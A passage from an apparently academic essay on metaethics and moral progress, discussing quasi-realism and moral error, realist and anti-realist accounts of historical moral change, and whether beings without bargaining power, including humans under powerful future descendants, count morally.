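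Blackburn also uses the idea of improvement to explain moral knowledge. He told Dall'Agnol that he firmly believes there should be a minimum wage, but doesn't claim to know it. He isn't an economist, and can imagine someone showing him that a minimum wage does more harm than good. He does claim to know that we shouldn't be unkind to children, because he can't imagine an improvement in his outlook that would overturn that conviction.

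*Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism* (Bex-Priestley 2018) illustrates how the process might go with a great hall full of hypothetical observers. Those further north are better informed, and those further east are more sensitive. Suppose I judge, from my modest position, that it was wrong to invade Iraq in 2003. I most admire Irene, who stands far to the north-east, and when I doubt my judgment I am allowing that she may disagree with it. But Irene may think that she could improve too. If she admires Jon's position more than her own, I should take her word for it and ask what Jon thinks.

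This chain might end with someone who sees no room for improvement, go on forever, or run in a circle if Jon turns out to admire Irene. Bex-Priestley says that in an endless chain the truth would be whatever no later observer overturns, and in a circle it would be whatever all its members agree on. If further improvement would always make us change our minds again, we would never settle on a truth.

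### When the paths fork

The chain may also divide, because Irene could equally admire two observers who would lead her in different directions. For example, a nurse called Ruth can't decide whether a doctor must tell a dying patient the truth when the patient hasn't asked for it. If she first spent a year with bereaved families who regret everything they left unsaid, she would conclude that the doctor must speak, and when she later met patients who did not want to know, she would think they needed help to face the news. If she first spent a year with patients who had heard the truth against their will, she would conclude that the doctor must wait for the patient to ask, and she would later see the families' regrets as an acceptable result. She would eventually learn the same facts either way, but the order in which she met these people would determine what struck her as most important.

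Suppose that the two possible Ruths are equally well informed, imaginative and coherent, and that no further improvement would make them agree. Then one of the best sets of attitudes includes "The doctor must speak" and the other includes its denial. If a true claim is one that belongs to *the* best set, there seems to be no truth about what the doctor must do. An expressivist who still insists on either answer is claiming a truth that her own account of truth doesn't provide.

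Blackburn replies that an improved sensibility will take the fork itself into account. If Ruth learns that an equally admirable version of herself would have reached the opposite conclusion, she has good reason to stop insisting on her own, and should conclude that speaking and waiting are both permissible for the doctor. Both versions of Ruth can accept this, so they no longer disagree. Blackburn uses an example from Hume, in which a reader prefers Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. The mature view is that none of the three is simply the best, and this is a truth about their merits that readers of every age can accept.

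The reply works well for Ruth because permission lies between the two duties. But in many moral disputes, permission is one of the two sides. Suppose that one path of improvement leads to the view that killing animals for food is wrong, and another leads to the view that it is permissible. Concluding that it is permissible would adopt the second view rather than reconcile the two, and the animals would bear the consequences. Someone at the end of the first path could say that the second path was worse because the people on it became insensitive to what animals feel. She may be right, but she is now using the disputed conviction to rank the paths. Under the boat metaphor, both she and her opponent may do this.

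Alternatively, the expressivist can accept that some moral questions have no determinate answer. Gamester accepts this for cases where reasonable outlooks disagree fundamentally. This concedes much less than giving up moral truth altogether, since every course of change we would call improvement may include most of what we care about. It also gives expressivists a use for the idea of mere change. If they accept that the question between two equally good outlooks is indeterminate, they should call a society's move from one to the other neither progress nor decline.

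### Egan's argument

If truth is what survives improvement, a mistake is something that improvement would remove. Blackburn uses this to explain how he can doubt his own moral opinions. He knows that other people's defects of information or imagination lead them to bad opinions, and it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt himself. Andy Egan argues in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007) that Blackburn has to exempt himself all the same. The argument has seven steps:

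1. There is no kind of moral error that other people can make but that I can know in advance I am immune to.
2. Call a moral belief stable if no change that the believer would regard as an improvement would lead her to abandon it.
3. Someone's stable moral belief can be mistaken. Gibbard describes an ideally coherent Caligula who aims only to make others suffer, and nothing that he would regard as an improvement would change his mind.
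4. For Blackburn, to think that a belief of mine might be mistaken is to think that some improvement might lead me to abandon it.
5. If my belief is stable, no improvement would lead me to abandon it. So I can't think that a belief of mine is both stable and mistaken.
6. I can think this of Caligula's belief, because when I judge him I go by the improvements that I admire, and he would reject them.
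7. I am therefore immune to a kind of error that other people can make, which contradicts the first step.

The argument allows an expressivist to doubt some of her present beliefs, since she can still suspect that she is badly informed or prejudiced. But she apparently can't suspect that no amount of honest improvement would bring her to the moral truth, although she can think this of anybody else.

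In his 2009 reply, Blackburn points out that the fifth step confuses stability with truth. A belief is stable if it would survive everything its holder *would regard as* an improvement, whereas on his account it is true if it would survive everything that *is* an improvement. A dogmatist regards hardly anything as an improvement, so nearly all his beliefs are stable, and in a modest moment he could see that this doesn't count in their favour. Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, agrees that Egan conflates the two and that his argument fails as stated.

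But expressivists have to say what state of mind a remark expresses, and Sebastian Köhler objected in 2015 that Blackburn had not done this for "I might be stably mistaken." On the face of it, the speaker believes that her opinion would survive every change she considers an improvement, and also that it might not survive certain changes she approves of. But the changes she approves of seem to be the same ones she considers improvements, so she contradicts herself.

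Ridge thinks the contradiction is only apparent, because I can believe that my view would survive while allowing that it could fail to, just as I can believe that no cars are coming while allowing that I may have missed one. The contradiction returns only if I am completely certain that my view is stable, and anyone that certain is already smug, whether or not she is an expressivist. Ridge's full solution assumes that an expressivist can make sense of degrees of confidence in moral claims, which he admits is a considerable assumption.

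Bex-Priestley argues that the problem arises even though none of us knows which of our beliefs are stable, because one of them may be, and we can ask what would follow if it were. An expressivist has to accept that if one of her beliefs is stable, it is true. To deny this, she would have to think it possible that improvement would remove the belief and also that no improvement would. A realist can deny it, because she thinks a belief might survive all improvement and still fail to match the facts. Bex-Priestley concludes that quasi-realists can't say quite everything that realists can. He welcomes this, partly because critics had complained that a completely successful quasi-realist would be indistinguishable from a realist.

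He offers the expressivist three ways to respond:

- She can hope that all paths of improvement eventually converge, so that nobody is beyond correction, not even Caligula.
- She can say that Caligula's moral claims are true for him and that he and she are not really disagreeing.
- She can accept the asymmetry between herself and others.

Bex-Priestley chooses the last, because he can't believe that Caligula speaks the truth. He denies that this makes him smug in the ordinary sense. He thinks any of his moral beliefs may be false, and that many people are better than he is at moral inquiry. But he can't think that his own false beliefs are beyond correction, and he calls it healthier to believe that we can always correct our mistakes.

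His argument depends on what counts as surviving improvement, which Ridge shows is ambiguous. I might judge a series of changes by the standards I have now, by those I would have at the end, or by those I would have at each stage. Ridge prefers the last reading, since a belief that is stable in that sense is one I could never rationally give up. But this reading leaves more room for doubt than Bex-Priestley allows. Suppose I think it would improve me to study the economics of farming and then to work for a year in a slaughterhouse. The economics might make me so hard-headed that I dismissed the slaughterhouse plan as sentimental. My belief that eating meat is permissible would then survive every change I endorsed at the time, yet I can suspect now that it is mistaken, because I can see how I might go wrong after the first step. The contradiction returns only if I trust every later version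 of myself completely, as when Bex-Priestley takes Irene's word about Jon. So an expressivist can make sense of being cut off from the truth by bad luck along the way, but not of a belief that is false even though every standpoint she has reason to trust would confirm it.

Lenman doubts that we need to make sense of it. He thinks smugness is a vice in moral conversation, where we try to settle disagreements with people we have to live with. I am smug if I demand more humility from you than I am prepared to show myself, and expressivists can avoid that as well as anyone. This answers the charge of smugness, but hardly the worry about truth, since someone can be open-minded in conversation and still wonder whether everyone in it is wrong. Lenman answers that for an expressivist, moral truth is not objective enough for us to be isolated from it. He follows Gibbard, who told another critic, Sharon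 Street, that quasi-realists should not try to imitate a "vast" realism that treats our judgments as signs of facts separate from us. They need only a more modest realism with standards for when to trust a judgment.

### Values we would never give up

Whether our descendants might rightly reject a value that we would never give up depends on why we would never give it up. If it is because we are stubborn, expressivists can easily agree that our descendants might be right. Many planters would never have given up slavery whatever anyone told them, and an expressivist who calls them wrong can suspect that she has a similar blind spot, perhaps about prisons or factory farms. If she does, she ought to side with the people who abandon her value after learning and imagining more.

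An expressivist can't say that her descendants might rightly reject a value that would survive every improvement she has reason to trust. Saying so would mean approving of some better standpoint from which they reject it, and by hypothesis there isn't one. A realist can say that such a value might still be false, though no inquiry could show her which one it was. In practice the difference is small, because an expressivist can't tell in advance which of her values would survive, so she can say of each one individually that her descendants might be right to reject it. Even Blackburn's confidence about kindness to children rests on his inability to imagine an improvement that would overturn it, and people in the past failed to imagine many things that later happened.

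An expressivist is not obliged to trust her descendants just because they come later. Bex-Priestley remarks that he has to check everyone he meets, including his own future selves, for signs of being like Caligula. The check matters most when values change slowly. Suppose that each generation admires composure a little more than the last and feels a little less pity, and that each regards the next step as greater maturity. After ten generations, people watch suffering with perfect calm. Gamester calls an outlook accessible if one can reach it through a series of changes, each an improvement by the standards of the outlook it changes. By that definition, the tenth generation's calm is accessible to the first. But the definition does not require the first generation to prefer the final outlook to its own, and here it would probably be appalled.

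An expressivist in the first generation therefore has to decide how far along the series to extend her trust. It makes sense to defer to people who know more than she does or who have understood lives that she has not. She has less reason to defer once the changes have begun to remove the pity that would have let people notice what was going wrong. She makes this judgment by her own standards, and the tenth generation will reject it. But they can't show that she is mistaken just by pointing out that the people who made each change approved of it.

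### Digital minds and a world of growth

In Case A, descendants come to give digital minds full moral weight, and most people who hold Blackburn's standards should call this progress. The descendants learned that these minds can suffer, and began to respond to that suffering as they already responded to pain in other beings. An expressivist can call this progress even if she doesn't yet feel much concern for digital minds herself. She may expect that she would feel it if she knew and imagined more, and in that case, her present indifference is a defect by her own standards.

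The expressivist can't promise that everyone will agree. Someone might accept that the minds suffer and still care only about human beings, and he might keep that preference through every change he would call an improvement. He would describe Case A as a decline, and the expressivist would say he was wrong. If she were less sure, for instance about whether a thousand identical copies should count a thousand times as much as one mind, she might suspect a fork like Ruth's and say that the question has no determinate answer. The suffering of a single mind is a much clearer case, because if she called it permissible to ignore that suffering, she would be siding with those who ignore it.

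The expressivist verdict is plainest in Case C, where agents who value only growth replace everyone else. An expressivist can judge this case without first finding an altruism failure or a complaint. Her present attitude to a future without friendship, curiosity or affection applies even if nobody in that future misses them, just as her attitude to cruelty applies to a world in which everyone enjoys it. If she values these things, she will call the replacement a terrible loss. The growth-seekers' approval would not change this, because it is one of the things she is judging.

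Lenman might resist calling this a moral verdict. He imagines the Others, clever beings in a remote galaxy whose morality we would find alien and perhaps horrible. Asked whether they are wrong, he answers that they "are just very different". On his view, moral thought exists to settle how to live with one another, and we will never have to live with the Others. We may find their behavior horrible, but only in the way we find earthquakes horrible. The growth-seekers would be at least as alien, and arguing with them would be equally pointless.

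But the Others are already there and have nothing to do with us, whereas the growth-seekers of Case C would replace our own descendants, and people living now may be able to influence whether that happens. An earthquake would become a moral matter if somebody could choose whether to cause it. On Gibbard's view, to judge that we ought to prevent the replacement is to plan to prevent it if we can. People living now can discuss whether to do that, and Lenman himself thinks moral conversation is for exactly this kind of problem. The people discussing it don't have to decide whether the growth-seekers would be making a mistake, or even whether they would have moral attitudes at all.

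The verdict still depends on the standards of the person giving it. A person who already cared about nothing except growth would welcome Case C, and she would be as entitled as anyone else to call it progress. Expressivists can tell her what she is leaving out and invite her to imagine it, but if she remains unmoved, they have no further fact to show her. This may matter little while almost nobody agrees with her, since the rest of us share enough standards to reason together about what to hand on, but it would matter a great deal if many of the people making that decision shared her view.

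## Does the history of moral change need moral facts to explain it?

Moral realists think that someone who welcomed a world devoted only to growth would be overlooking a moral fact, and some of them find evidence for such facts in history. Over a few centuries, people in most countries came to condemn slavery, torture and conquest. A realist can explain this change as the gradual discovery that these practices are wrong. Albersmeier observes that realists often cite moral progress in support of their view but seldom explain how it supports it, and she names Michael Huemer as an exception.

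Sauer, who is an anti-realist, reduces the argument to its simplest form:

1. There is moral progress.
2. Moral progress requires moral facts that do not depend on anyone's mind.
3. Therefore there are such facts.

He points out that "requires" is ambiguous. It may mean that moral facts helped cause the progress, or only that we have to assume them to understand a change as an improvement. Similarly, we need the laws of logic to say why one piece of reasoning is better than another, even though those laws don't cause anyone to reason.

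Historical evidence can offer little support for the weaker claim, because it can help us apply a criterion of progress but not choose one. Kitcher, the proceduralists and the expressivists all offer criteria that don't refer to independent moral facts. A realist may find these criteria inadequate, but new discoveries about the abolitionists wouldn't strengthen that objection.

The causal claim is more open to evidence, which some people look for in sudden changes of mind. Someone who gives up fraud may feel that something outside her forced her to change against her own interests. Sauer denies that this feeling shows a moral fact caused the change. He quotes the philosopher Waller, who traces his concern for animals to seeing *Bambi* at an impressionable age and thinks he might have remained a contented meat-eater if he had seen *Rambo* instead. People also convert to worse views. A recruit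 to a violent sect may feel just as strongly that he was compelled by the truth, but no realist would explain his conversion by a moral fact.

### The liberal trend

Huemer looks at whole societies instead. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he argues that human values have become more liberal for millennia, and much faster in the last two centuries. By "liberal" he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of the individual and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion. His evidence covers many practices:

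- By the estimates he cites, between 10% and 30% of deaths in early and small-scale societies came at the hands of other people, mostly in war.
- Europe had about 35 murders per 100,000 people a year in 1300 and has about 3 today, a smaller fall than the fiftyfold one that Buchanan and Powell report.
- Over the past 400 years, Europe and most of the world abolished judicial torture.
- Over the past 200 years, every country made slavery illegal.
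- No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards. By 2010 about half were. Huemer dates the spread of votes for women from about 1920.
- The British and French empires collapsed in the twentieth century, in India's case after largely non-violent protest.

Not all of this is moral change, and Huemer accepts that many factors contributed to the fall in violence. But he gives good evidence that attitudes changed too. In 1804 Aaron Burr, the vice-president of the United States, killed Alexander Hamilton in a duel over disparaging remarks, which would be unthinkable for men in their position now.

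The trend is also less smooth than Huemer suggests. He finds it hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved the other way, but Europeans reintroduced slavery in the New World, and Nazi Germany made racism official policy in the middle of the period when he sees the fastest progress. His figures for democracy stop in 2010, and some countries have since become less democratic. He also measures the past by values he holds, and Yudkowsky warns that even random change can look like progress when measured that way. Still, random change would hardly have led every country to outlaw slavery within two centuries, so the trend needs some other explanation.

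### Huemer's explanation

Huemer argues that genes cannot explain the trend towards liberal values. If these values had always helped people to reproduce, they should have appeared much earlier. If they never did, natural selection does not explain them. If they began to help only recently, the change was too fast to be genetic, since Americans did not lose a gene for racism in the 1960s. He also considers a gene that makes people illiberal in hard times and liberal in comfort, an idea close to Buchanan and Powell's threat-cue model. He sees no reason why selection would favour such a gene, and he points out that aristocrats were rich and secure but oppressed everybody else. Buchanan and Powell can answer the first point by citing the benefits of trade and alliances, but the aristocrats are harder for them to explain, unless many of them felt threatened by the people they ruled.

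Huemer agrees that culture explains why a person today grows up opposed to slavery, but he asks why so many cultures changed in the same direction. If slavery declined because it suited industry less well than farming, he thinks it would be a coincidence that other causes were making democracy, votes for women and the rejection of torture more popular at the same time, and that all these changes fit a single moral outlook.

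Huemer proposes that people slowly overcame their biases. He thinks people can grasp some moral truths by reason, as they grasp truths of mathematics, but emotion, desire and upbringing distort their judgment. Some people are a little less biased than their neighbours and can recognise a little more of the truth, though rarely all of it, because it is hard to think far beyond one's own culture. John Locke, for example, argued that it was wrong to persecute people of other religions, yet he refused to tolerate atheists because he thought their oaths were worthless. Once a society had accepted Locke's position, later reformers could extend it. Huemer expects reformers to win in the long run because they reason better than their opponents and because reflective people more often become writers, professors and leaders.

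On this account, the injustice of slavery explains abolition by making it predictable, though moral facts don't cause anything. Moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and slavery is seriously unjust, so people would probably come to regard it as unjust. People tend to abolish what they generally regard as seriously unjust.

Huemer's proposal has the merit of explaining all the changes together, but its mechanism is doubtful. The people he quotes praising war or defending slavery include Aristotle, Nietzsche and Émile Zola, who were reflective and influential. Clever people may see through prejudices more often than others do, but they have also supplied arguments for them. Sauer adds that humans could reason, and influential people argued against bias, long before the trend accelerated, so something besides reasoning must explain its timing. He also doubts that removing bias is enough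 to produce knowledge. If concern for our own group is merely a product of evolution, extending it consistently to everyone does not turn it into insight. An anti-realist can therefore accept much of Huemer's story and describe it as people more consistently applying a concern they already had.

### Moral facts that could be causes

In *How Moral Facts Cause Moral Progress*, Luco (2019) identifies objective moral facts with natural facts that can have effects. These are facts about what impartially promotes well-being in a population facing a social dilemma, where each person does best by looking after their own interests but everyone does worse if all do so. Luco describes how such facts could cause some progressive changes, and argues that his account fits research on the evolution of moral thinking and on mass political movements. Peter Railton made a related proposal in 1986, which Sauer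 discusses. On his view, when a society neglects some of its members, they may organise and cause unrest, and the society restores order by meeting their demands.

Natural facts of this kind clearly help to cause reform. Slavery made the lives of slaves terrible, which helps to explain why they fled and revolted, and why freed Africans who toured Britain moved their audiences. Anti-realists agree that slavery was terrible for the slaves. They deny only that this fact, or any other fact about well-being, is the same thing as the wrongness of slavery. A planter could admit that abolition would increase well-being, counted impartially, but see no reason to count impartially. We can't learn from history whether Luco is right to identify the harm with a moral fact.

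### Explanations without independent moral facts

Sauer prefers an explanation by Joseph Henrich. In the Middle Ages the western Church restricted whom people could marry, for example by forbidding marriage between cousins, and so broke up the large kin groups on which many societies rely. People who could no longer depend on a clan had to deal with strangers. Over the centuries, Henrich argues, they came to think more analytically, control themselves better, treat strangers more fairly and organise themselves by voluntary agreement. Liberal values suited such people. Sauer remarks that Henrich explains this without mentioning objective moral facts.

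That omission proves little, since a historian could explain the spread of arithmetic by the needs of merchants, and arithmetic would still have right answers. Timing is also a problem for Henrich's account, because the Church had been breaking up kin groups for centuries when Europeans began to carry millions of Africans into slavery. The account explains fairness to strangers better than it explains abolition, and it cannot by itself explain changes outside the West.

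Other causes can provide some of this help. Sauer mentions that Hopster and Nathan Cofnas appeal to causes such as socialisation, economic growth and the need to solve problems of cooperation. These causes weaken Huemer's argument from coincidence, because the changes on his list were not independent. Colonised peoples claimed the self-government that democrats demanded at home, and campaigners for women and for black Americans both spoke of rights. Countries imitated and pressured one another. In 1948 they negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights at the United Nations, soon after a war against a violently racist regime. Many countries were also becoming richer, healthier and better educated, which could have changed attitudes on several issues at once.

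Slavery shows why such conditions matter. Pleasants, a philosopher who has studied the history of abolition, points out that people had questioned slavery long before the great campaigns against it. He argues that the campaigns succeeded only when wage labour offered a workable alternative. A realist can accept this, because people may need favourable conditions to see a truth or act on it. But she then has to explain the timing of abolition by the same causes the anti-realist cites.

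Reasoning can also change moral beliefs without any perception of independent facts. Victor Kumar imagines a dog owner who condemns dog fighting but eats meat from factory farms. A friend asks him what the difference is, and if he can't find one, he has to change his mind about something. Huemer would object that logic alone doesn't determine which belief to give up, since the man could decide to approve of dog fighting. In practice he loves his dog too much to do that, so his existing attitudes determine how he changes his mind. Someone with different attitudes could reason just as consistently to the opposite conclusion.

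Cofnas gives self-interest a larger role. According to *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism* (Arvan, 2021), Cofnas explains the convergence on liberal values by self-interest and its long-term effects, and denies that these track moral truth. Arvan objects that if moral facts are themselves facts about what enlightened self-interest requires, people who pursue their interests intelligently will tend to find them. So two philosophers could agree about all the causes of the change and still disagree about whether it led people to moral facts.

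### Do social causes count against realism?

The evidence of social causes is a bigger problem for Huemer's kind of realism, in which moral facts are not part of nature and cause nothing. People take many of their moral beliefs from their own group, from prejudice or from what others say in public, and these influences spread errors as easily as truths. If the influences are not connected to the non-natural facts, they would lead us to true beliefs only by remarkable luck. If they are connected, realists must explain how, and an intuition of facts that cause nothing is more obscure than the explanations that historians and psychologists already give. Critics conclude that we do not know any non-natural moral facts. Their argument does not apply to Luco's natural facts, or to constructivism and quasi-realism, which connect moral truth more closely with how people reason and what they care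 about.

Huemer's partial reply is that a person can know slavery is wrong if she learned it from a society that found it out reliably. He compares this to his own belief that the earth is about 4.5 billion years old. He believes it because his culture taught him so, although in most periods of history anyone who trusted their culture on this question would have been wrong. His belief is still knowledge, because scientists reached the figure by a reliable method.

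This shows that a belief is not discredited just because we got it from our culture. But Kitcher's question about Woolman still applies, because Huemer has no account of how injustice affects anyone's beliefs. Huemer answers that mathematical facts don't cause anything either, yet we know some of them. One weakness of this comparison is that mathematicians can check one another's proofs line by line and nearly always end up agreeing, whereas a reformer and a slaveholder may check each other's reasoning and find that they differ only about whose suffering matters.

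### Was there any disagreement to begin with?

Huemer and most of his critics assume that societies once had very different moralities and have grown more alike. Sauer denies this. He argues that people have always agreed on the fundamental values, so there is no convergence for moral facts to explain. Apparent moral conflicts often turn out to be conflicts about other facts. Socialists and capitalists may both want the poor to do well, for example, and disagree about which economy would achieve it. Sauer has several kinds of evidence:

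- Sharon Street lists judgments that natural selection has probably made almost universal, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should repay good treatment.
- Oliver Curry and colleagues searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including helping kin, returning favours, dividing things fairly and respecting property. In 99.9% of cases, people considered the behaviour good.
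- Shalom Schwartz had 25,863 adults in 44 countries rate ten values, such as benevolence, tradition and security. All ten had support everywhere.
- Jonathan Haidt traces moral beliefs to six concerns, including harm, fairness and loyalty. Liberals stress harm and fairness more than conservatives do, but almost everyone responds to all six.

Sauer adds that the remaining differences are small compared with what they could have been. In the ultimatum game, the Maragoli of Kenya think fairness requires an offer of about 25% of the money, while Americans think it requires about 45%. No society thinks that cooperation is bad, or that people should spend their lives screaming at purple things. People's beliefs about the origin of the world vary much more than their moral beliefs do.

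This is good evidence that human moralities share a core, but weaker evidence about the distant past, because Schwartz questioned people in the late twentieth century, after most of the changes on Huemer's list. Curry's records go back several centuries and are more relevant, but even a slaveholding society can approve of courage, sharing fairly and returning favours among its free members. Two societies can also share all ten of Schwartz's values but rank them so differently that one puts tradition first and burns heretics, while the other puts tolerance first and protects them.

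Sauer accepts that people disagree about who belongs within the circle of moral concern. He thinks these disputes are morally urgent but matter less to metaethics, because both sides agree that suffering is bad and differ only about who belongs. But someone who knows that a slave suffers and thinks it does not matter shares with the abolitionist only the belief that some people's suffering is bad. Abolition, women's suffrage and decolonisation all changed who counted, or how much. So most of Huemer's trend would still need an explanation even if Sauer were right about fundamental values, and Sauer himself looks for one in cultural evolution and institutions.

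Sauer also argues from moral agreement against realism. He says that where there are independent facts to discover, a few experts usually learn things that most people don't know or can't believe, as physicists have. Moral philosophers have discovered hardly anything of this kind. The argument has some force against Huemer, who compares ethics with the sciences. But realism alone doesn't imply anything about how hard moral facts are to find, and some of the philosophers Sauer quotes think that any intelligent person already knows what morality requires. Older critics treated moral disagreement as evidence against realism, Huemer treats growing agreement as evidence for it, and Sauer treats agreement as evidence against it. A realist can account for any of these patterns by changing her view of how hard moral facts are to know, so none of them is strong evidence.

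### What the record can decide

Historians can rule out some explanations of moral change, such as genetic change as the cause of the end of racial segregation. They can test others, for instance by asking whether attitudes changed after excluded groups gained a hearing. But they have not settled even the role of reasoning. In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024), Paul Rehren and Charlie Blunden examine the popular view that progress often happens because many people reason their way to better moral beliefs. They conclude that we have no idea whether moral reasoning causes moral progress, and they distinguish direct from indirect causes. Reasoning would be a direct cause if the arguments in an abolitionist pamphlet changed a reader's mind, and an indirect cause if her grandson opposed slavery only because he grew up after those arguments had changed the law.

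Huemer needs to show both that people reasoned and that their reasoning responded to independent moral facts. To test this directly, we would have to compare our history with one in which slaves suffered just as much but slavery was not wrong. Nobody can observe such a history, and most realists would say it is impossible. Anti-realists have a modest advantage here, because realists also accept the causes that anti-realists cite. This weakens the case for realism only if that case depends on explaining history, and many realists have other arguments for moral facts.

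The liberal trend is weak evidence about how agents with other origins would change, whatever caused it. If Henrich is right, the trend owes a lot to a change in human families. If trade and self-interest drove it, it depended on people who needed one another and could harm one another. Consistency led people to extend a concern they already felt for someone. An AI agent might have no relatives, no need of its neighbours and no concern for anyone. The values humans share probably come from natural selection and group life, so their universality among humans is little reason to expect them in minds with a different history.

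Huemer's realism does not by itself support a more hopeful prediction, because his explanation of abolition also needs the premise that human beings tend to abolish what they regard as seriously unjust. On his view, any sufficiently rational agent could grasp the moral truths that reason reveals, but a non-human agent might recognise that a practice was unjust and have no wish to end it.

Even the human evidence includes fewer independent cases than it seems to. Every country has outlawed slavery, but these countries traded with, conquered and copied one another, so their bans are closer to one case than to nearly two hundred. If AI agents trained on human writing came to share liberal values, they would not add another independent case, because they would have learned those values from us.

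## Who counts when some have no power to bargain?

Many of the people who won moral consideration in the past had some power. Slaves could flee or revolt, workers could strike, and colonised peoples could make their countries ungovernable. In Case D, powerful descendants keep humans peaceful and powerless and give their wishes no weight, and the humans have no such means of putting pressure on them. A theory can condemn this arrangement only if it counts those who have nothing to offer and cannot threaten anyone.

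### Two aims that once coincided

This question is hardest for functional views. Buchanan (2012), in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, argues that Kitcher shifts between saying ethics was meant to remedy altruism failures and saying it was meant only to avoid the quarrels they cause.

Buchanan also explains that the difference is easy to miss because the two aims called for the same conduct in Kitcher's early bands. Every adult there could credibly threaten to withhold help that the others needed, and so had something like a veto over the rules.

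Invented figures show how the aims diverge. The hill families and the river families share a valley. The hill families control the grain store and take more than their share, and the river families complain. At first the hill families need the river families' help to defend the valley, but later they build a wall and no longer need it. The table gives the number of days of work the hill families would lose each year under each of three responses.

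| Response to the complaint | Before the wall | After the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 100 | 40 |
| Suppress it by force | 120 | 10 |
| Share the grain | 30 | 30 |

Before the wall is built, ignoring the complaint leads to brawls and a weak defence, and suppressing it means guarding neighbours who are just as strong. Sharing is by far the easiest way to keep the peace. After the wall is built, a few armed guards can keep order for 10 days' work a year. If the hill families care only about avoiding trouble, they should then stop sharing, even though the river families want the grain as much as before.

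The table leaves out what the river families lose. Suppose going without the grain is as bad for them as 50 extra days of work. If their days count equally, the total burden of suppression is 10 + 50 = 60 days, and sharing, at 30, is better again. If each of their days counts for only a fraction *w* of a hill family's day, the total is 10 + 50*w*, which is more than 30 only if *w* is greater than 0.4. So giving the river families' wishes *some* weight may not be enough to protect them.

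Buchanan complains that Kitcher never says whether altruism requires giving everybody's wishes equal weight or only some weight. He points out that rules that acknowledge everybody's wishes can range from equal treatment to extreme inequality. Kitcher replies that altruism comes in many forms and degrees, and that the task of ethics is to work out which to encourage. That is reasonable, but it means that we can't derive the value of *w* from the function of ethics, and the result in the example depends entirely on *w*.

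In Case D, *w* is zero, and the descendants' wealth would not protect the humans by itself. If satisfying every human wish took the descendants a day's work and keeping the humans quiet took a minute's, suppression would still be easier. Wealth would help only if some of the descendants cared a little about the humans.

Buchanan doubts that early societies were so equal. He cites evidence that women have an inferior position in many premodern societies. He also suspects that weak members needed the band more than it needed them, and that a band would have worked harder to keep an outstanding hunter. Kitcher calls the evidence about women controversial. He relies on studies such as Richard Lee's work on the !Kung, hunter-gatherers who go to great lengths to maintain equality, and argues that coalitions of around 80 people had to stand together against their rivals. Evidence about such remote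 times is unlikely to settle the dispute. But both philosophers agree that the equality, if it existed, is gone, so Kitcher still has to explain why everyone should still count in ethics.

Buchanan suggests two explanations that could fill the gap. People may have reasoned about their norms and come to value each person regardless of what that person could threaten. Alternatively, societies that suppressed some of their members may have competed less successfully with others, perhaps because they wasted talent. The second process would not protect humans in Case D, because far more capable descendants would lose little by wasting human talent. The first might, but only if the descendants' reasoning led them to care about humans.

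### Does repression fall outside ethics?

Kitcher places rule by a repressive elite outside the ethical project because such an elite treats only the symptoms of altruism failure. Buchanan objects that this verdict already depends on a moral commitment to acknowledging everyone's wishes. Kitcher denies this, saying that a solution has to consider every member of a group because the members need one another, altruism failures can arise between any two of them, and these failures are so frequent.

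In Case D the humans depend on the descendants for everything, while the descendants do not depend on the humans at all. Kitcher's comparison with disease also fails here. A doctor can find the cause of a symptom by observation, but she also has to know who her patient is. If the only patient is the descendants' society, it is in excellent health, because human frustration never disturbs it, but if the humans are patients too, something is badly wrong. Kitcher can establish by observation that the humans have a problem, since almost any human would be frustrated in their position, but he needs a moral premise to conclude that the descendants' ethics ought to solve it.

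Kitcher could also appeal to his coherence test, which requires an ideal of the good to fit a method of discussion. He doubts that an elitist could pass it, or even find a rule for deciding whose wishes to ignore. Human elites have usually relied on false claims about the people they excluded, but the descendants in Case D could admit only those who can follow their discussions, and it might be true that no human can. Among themselves they could reason carefully, treat one another with sympathy and unanimously endorse an ideal on which descendants flourish and human wishes count for nothing. That ideal would fit their method of discussion. Kitcher warns that people who reject ethics risk returning to the life of a chimpanzee troop, but the descendants wouldn't run that risk, because they would keep ethics for themselves. To rule out their stance, Kitcher has to add another moral premise,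 that everyone affected by a decision should have a voice in it.

Kitcher can consistently accept both premises, since he never claimed to derive values from facts alone. He also distinguishes what progress is from how people come to make it, and admits that he hasn't explained the latter. So he could still be right about Case D, but Buchanan's criticism shows that he can condemn it only because he already thinks that powerless people count. His history of why early humans had to listen to one another doesn't support that conviction where listening is unnecessary.

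### Standing without strategic value

Human societies already include many members who cannot bargain. Buchanan describes a view, which he calls "morality as self-interested reciprocity", that individuals have moral standing only because they can benefit or harm others. He finds versions of it in Epicurus and Hobbes, and the most systematic one in the contemporary philosopher David Gauthier. The idea of human rights contradicts this view, because people are supposed to have them simply as human beings. Buchanan cites historians who trace the modern human rights movement to the horrors of the Second World War. He regards the Nazis' treatment of people they called "useless eaters" as the ultimate practical expression of the reciprocity view.

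Buchanan and Powell call a morality "subject-centred" if it gives individuals standing whether or not they can contribute anything. They point out that people act on such a morality as well as profess it. Many countries spend considerable sums on the legal rights of people with intellectual disabilities, even when their economies are under strain.

Infants, severely disabled people and many animals can neither contribute much to cooperation nor threaten it. Sauer reports that Buchanan and Powell use these cases to pose a dilemma for functional views in general. If a functionalist denies that treating these groups better is moral progress, hardly anyone will agree. If she accepts that it is, she can't explain why by appealing to what morality does for cooperation. Kitcher appeals to domestication to include animals, but Buchanan and Powell think this only confirms how closely he ties ethics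 to cooperating groups.

The dilemma defeats the view that ethics exists only to keep the peace, but it is less effective against a functionalist who wants to remedy altruism failures for their own sake. Anyone can see what a hungry infant wants, so ignoring her is an altruism failure even if she can't retaliate. But remedying altruism failures for their own sake is the moralised version of the function, and a functionalist who adopts it can no longer justify it by the needs of cooperation.

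Kitcher sometimes argues from the threat of retaliation. Buchanan and Powell quote his claim that great inequality can't last, because technology gives the poor and oppressed more and more means of violence. They reply that the harms of global inequality fall mainly on the people at the bottom, and Buchanan adds that the rich have been remarkably good at insulating themselves. Whoever is right about the present, this argument applies to people only while they can retaliate. In Case D, technology has taken that power away from humans.

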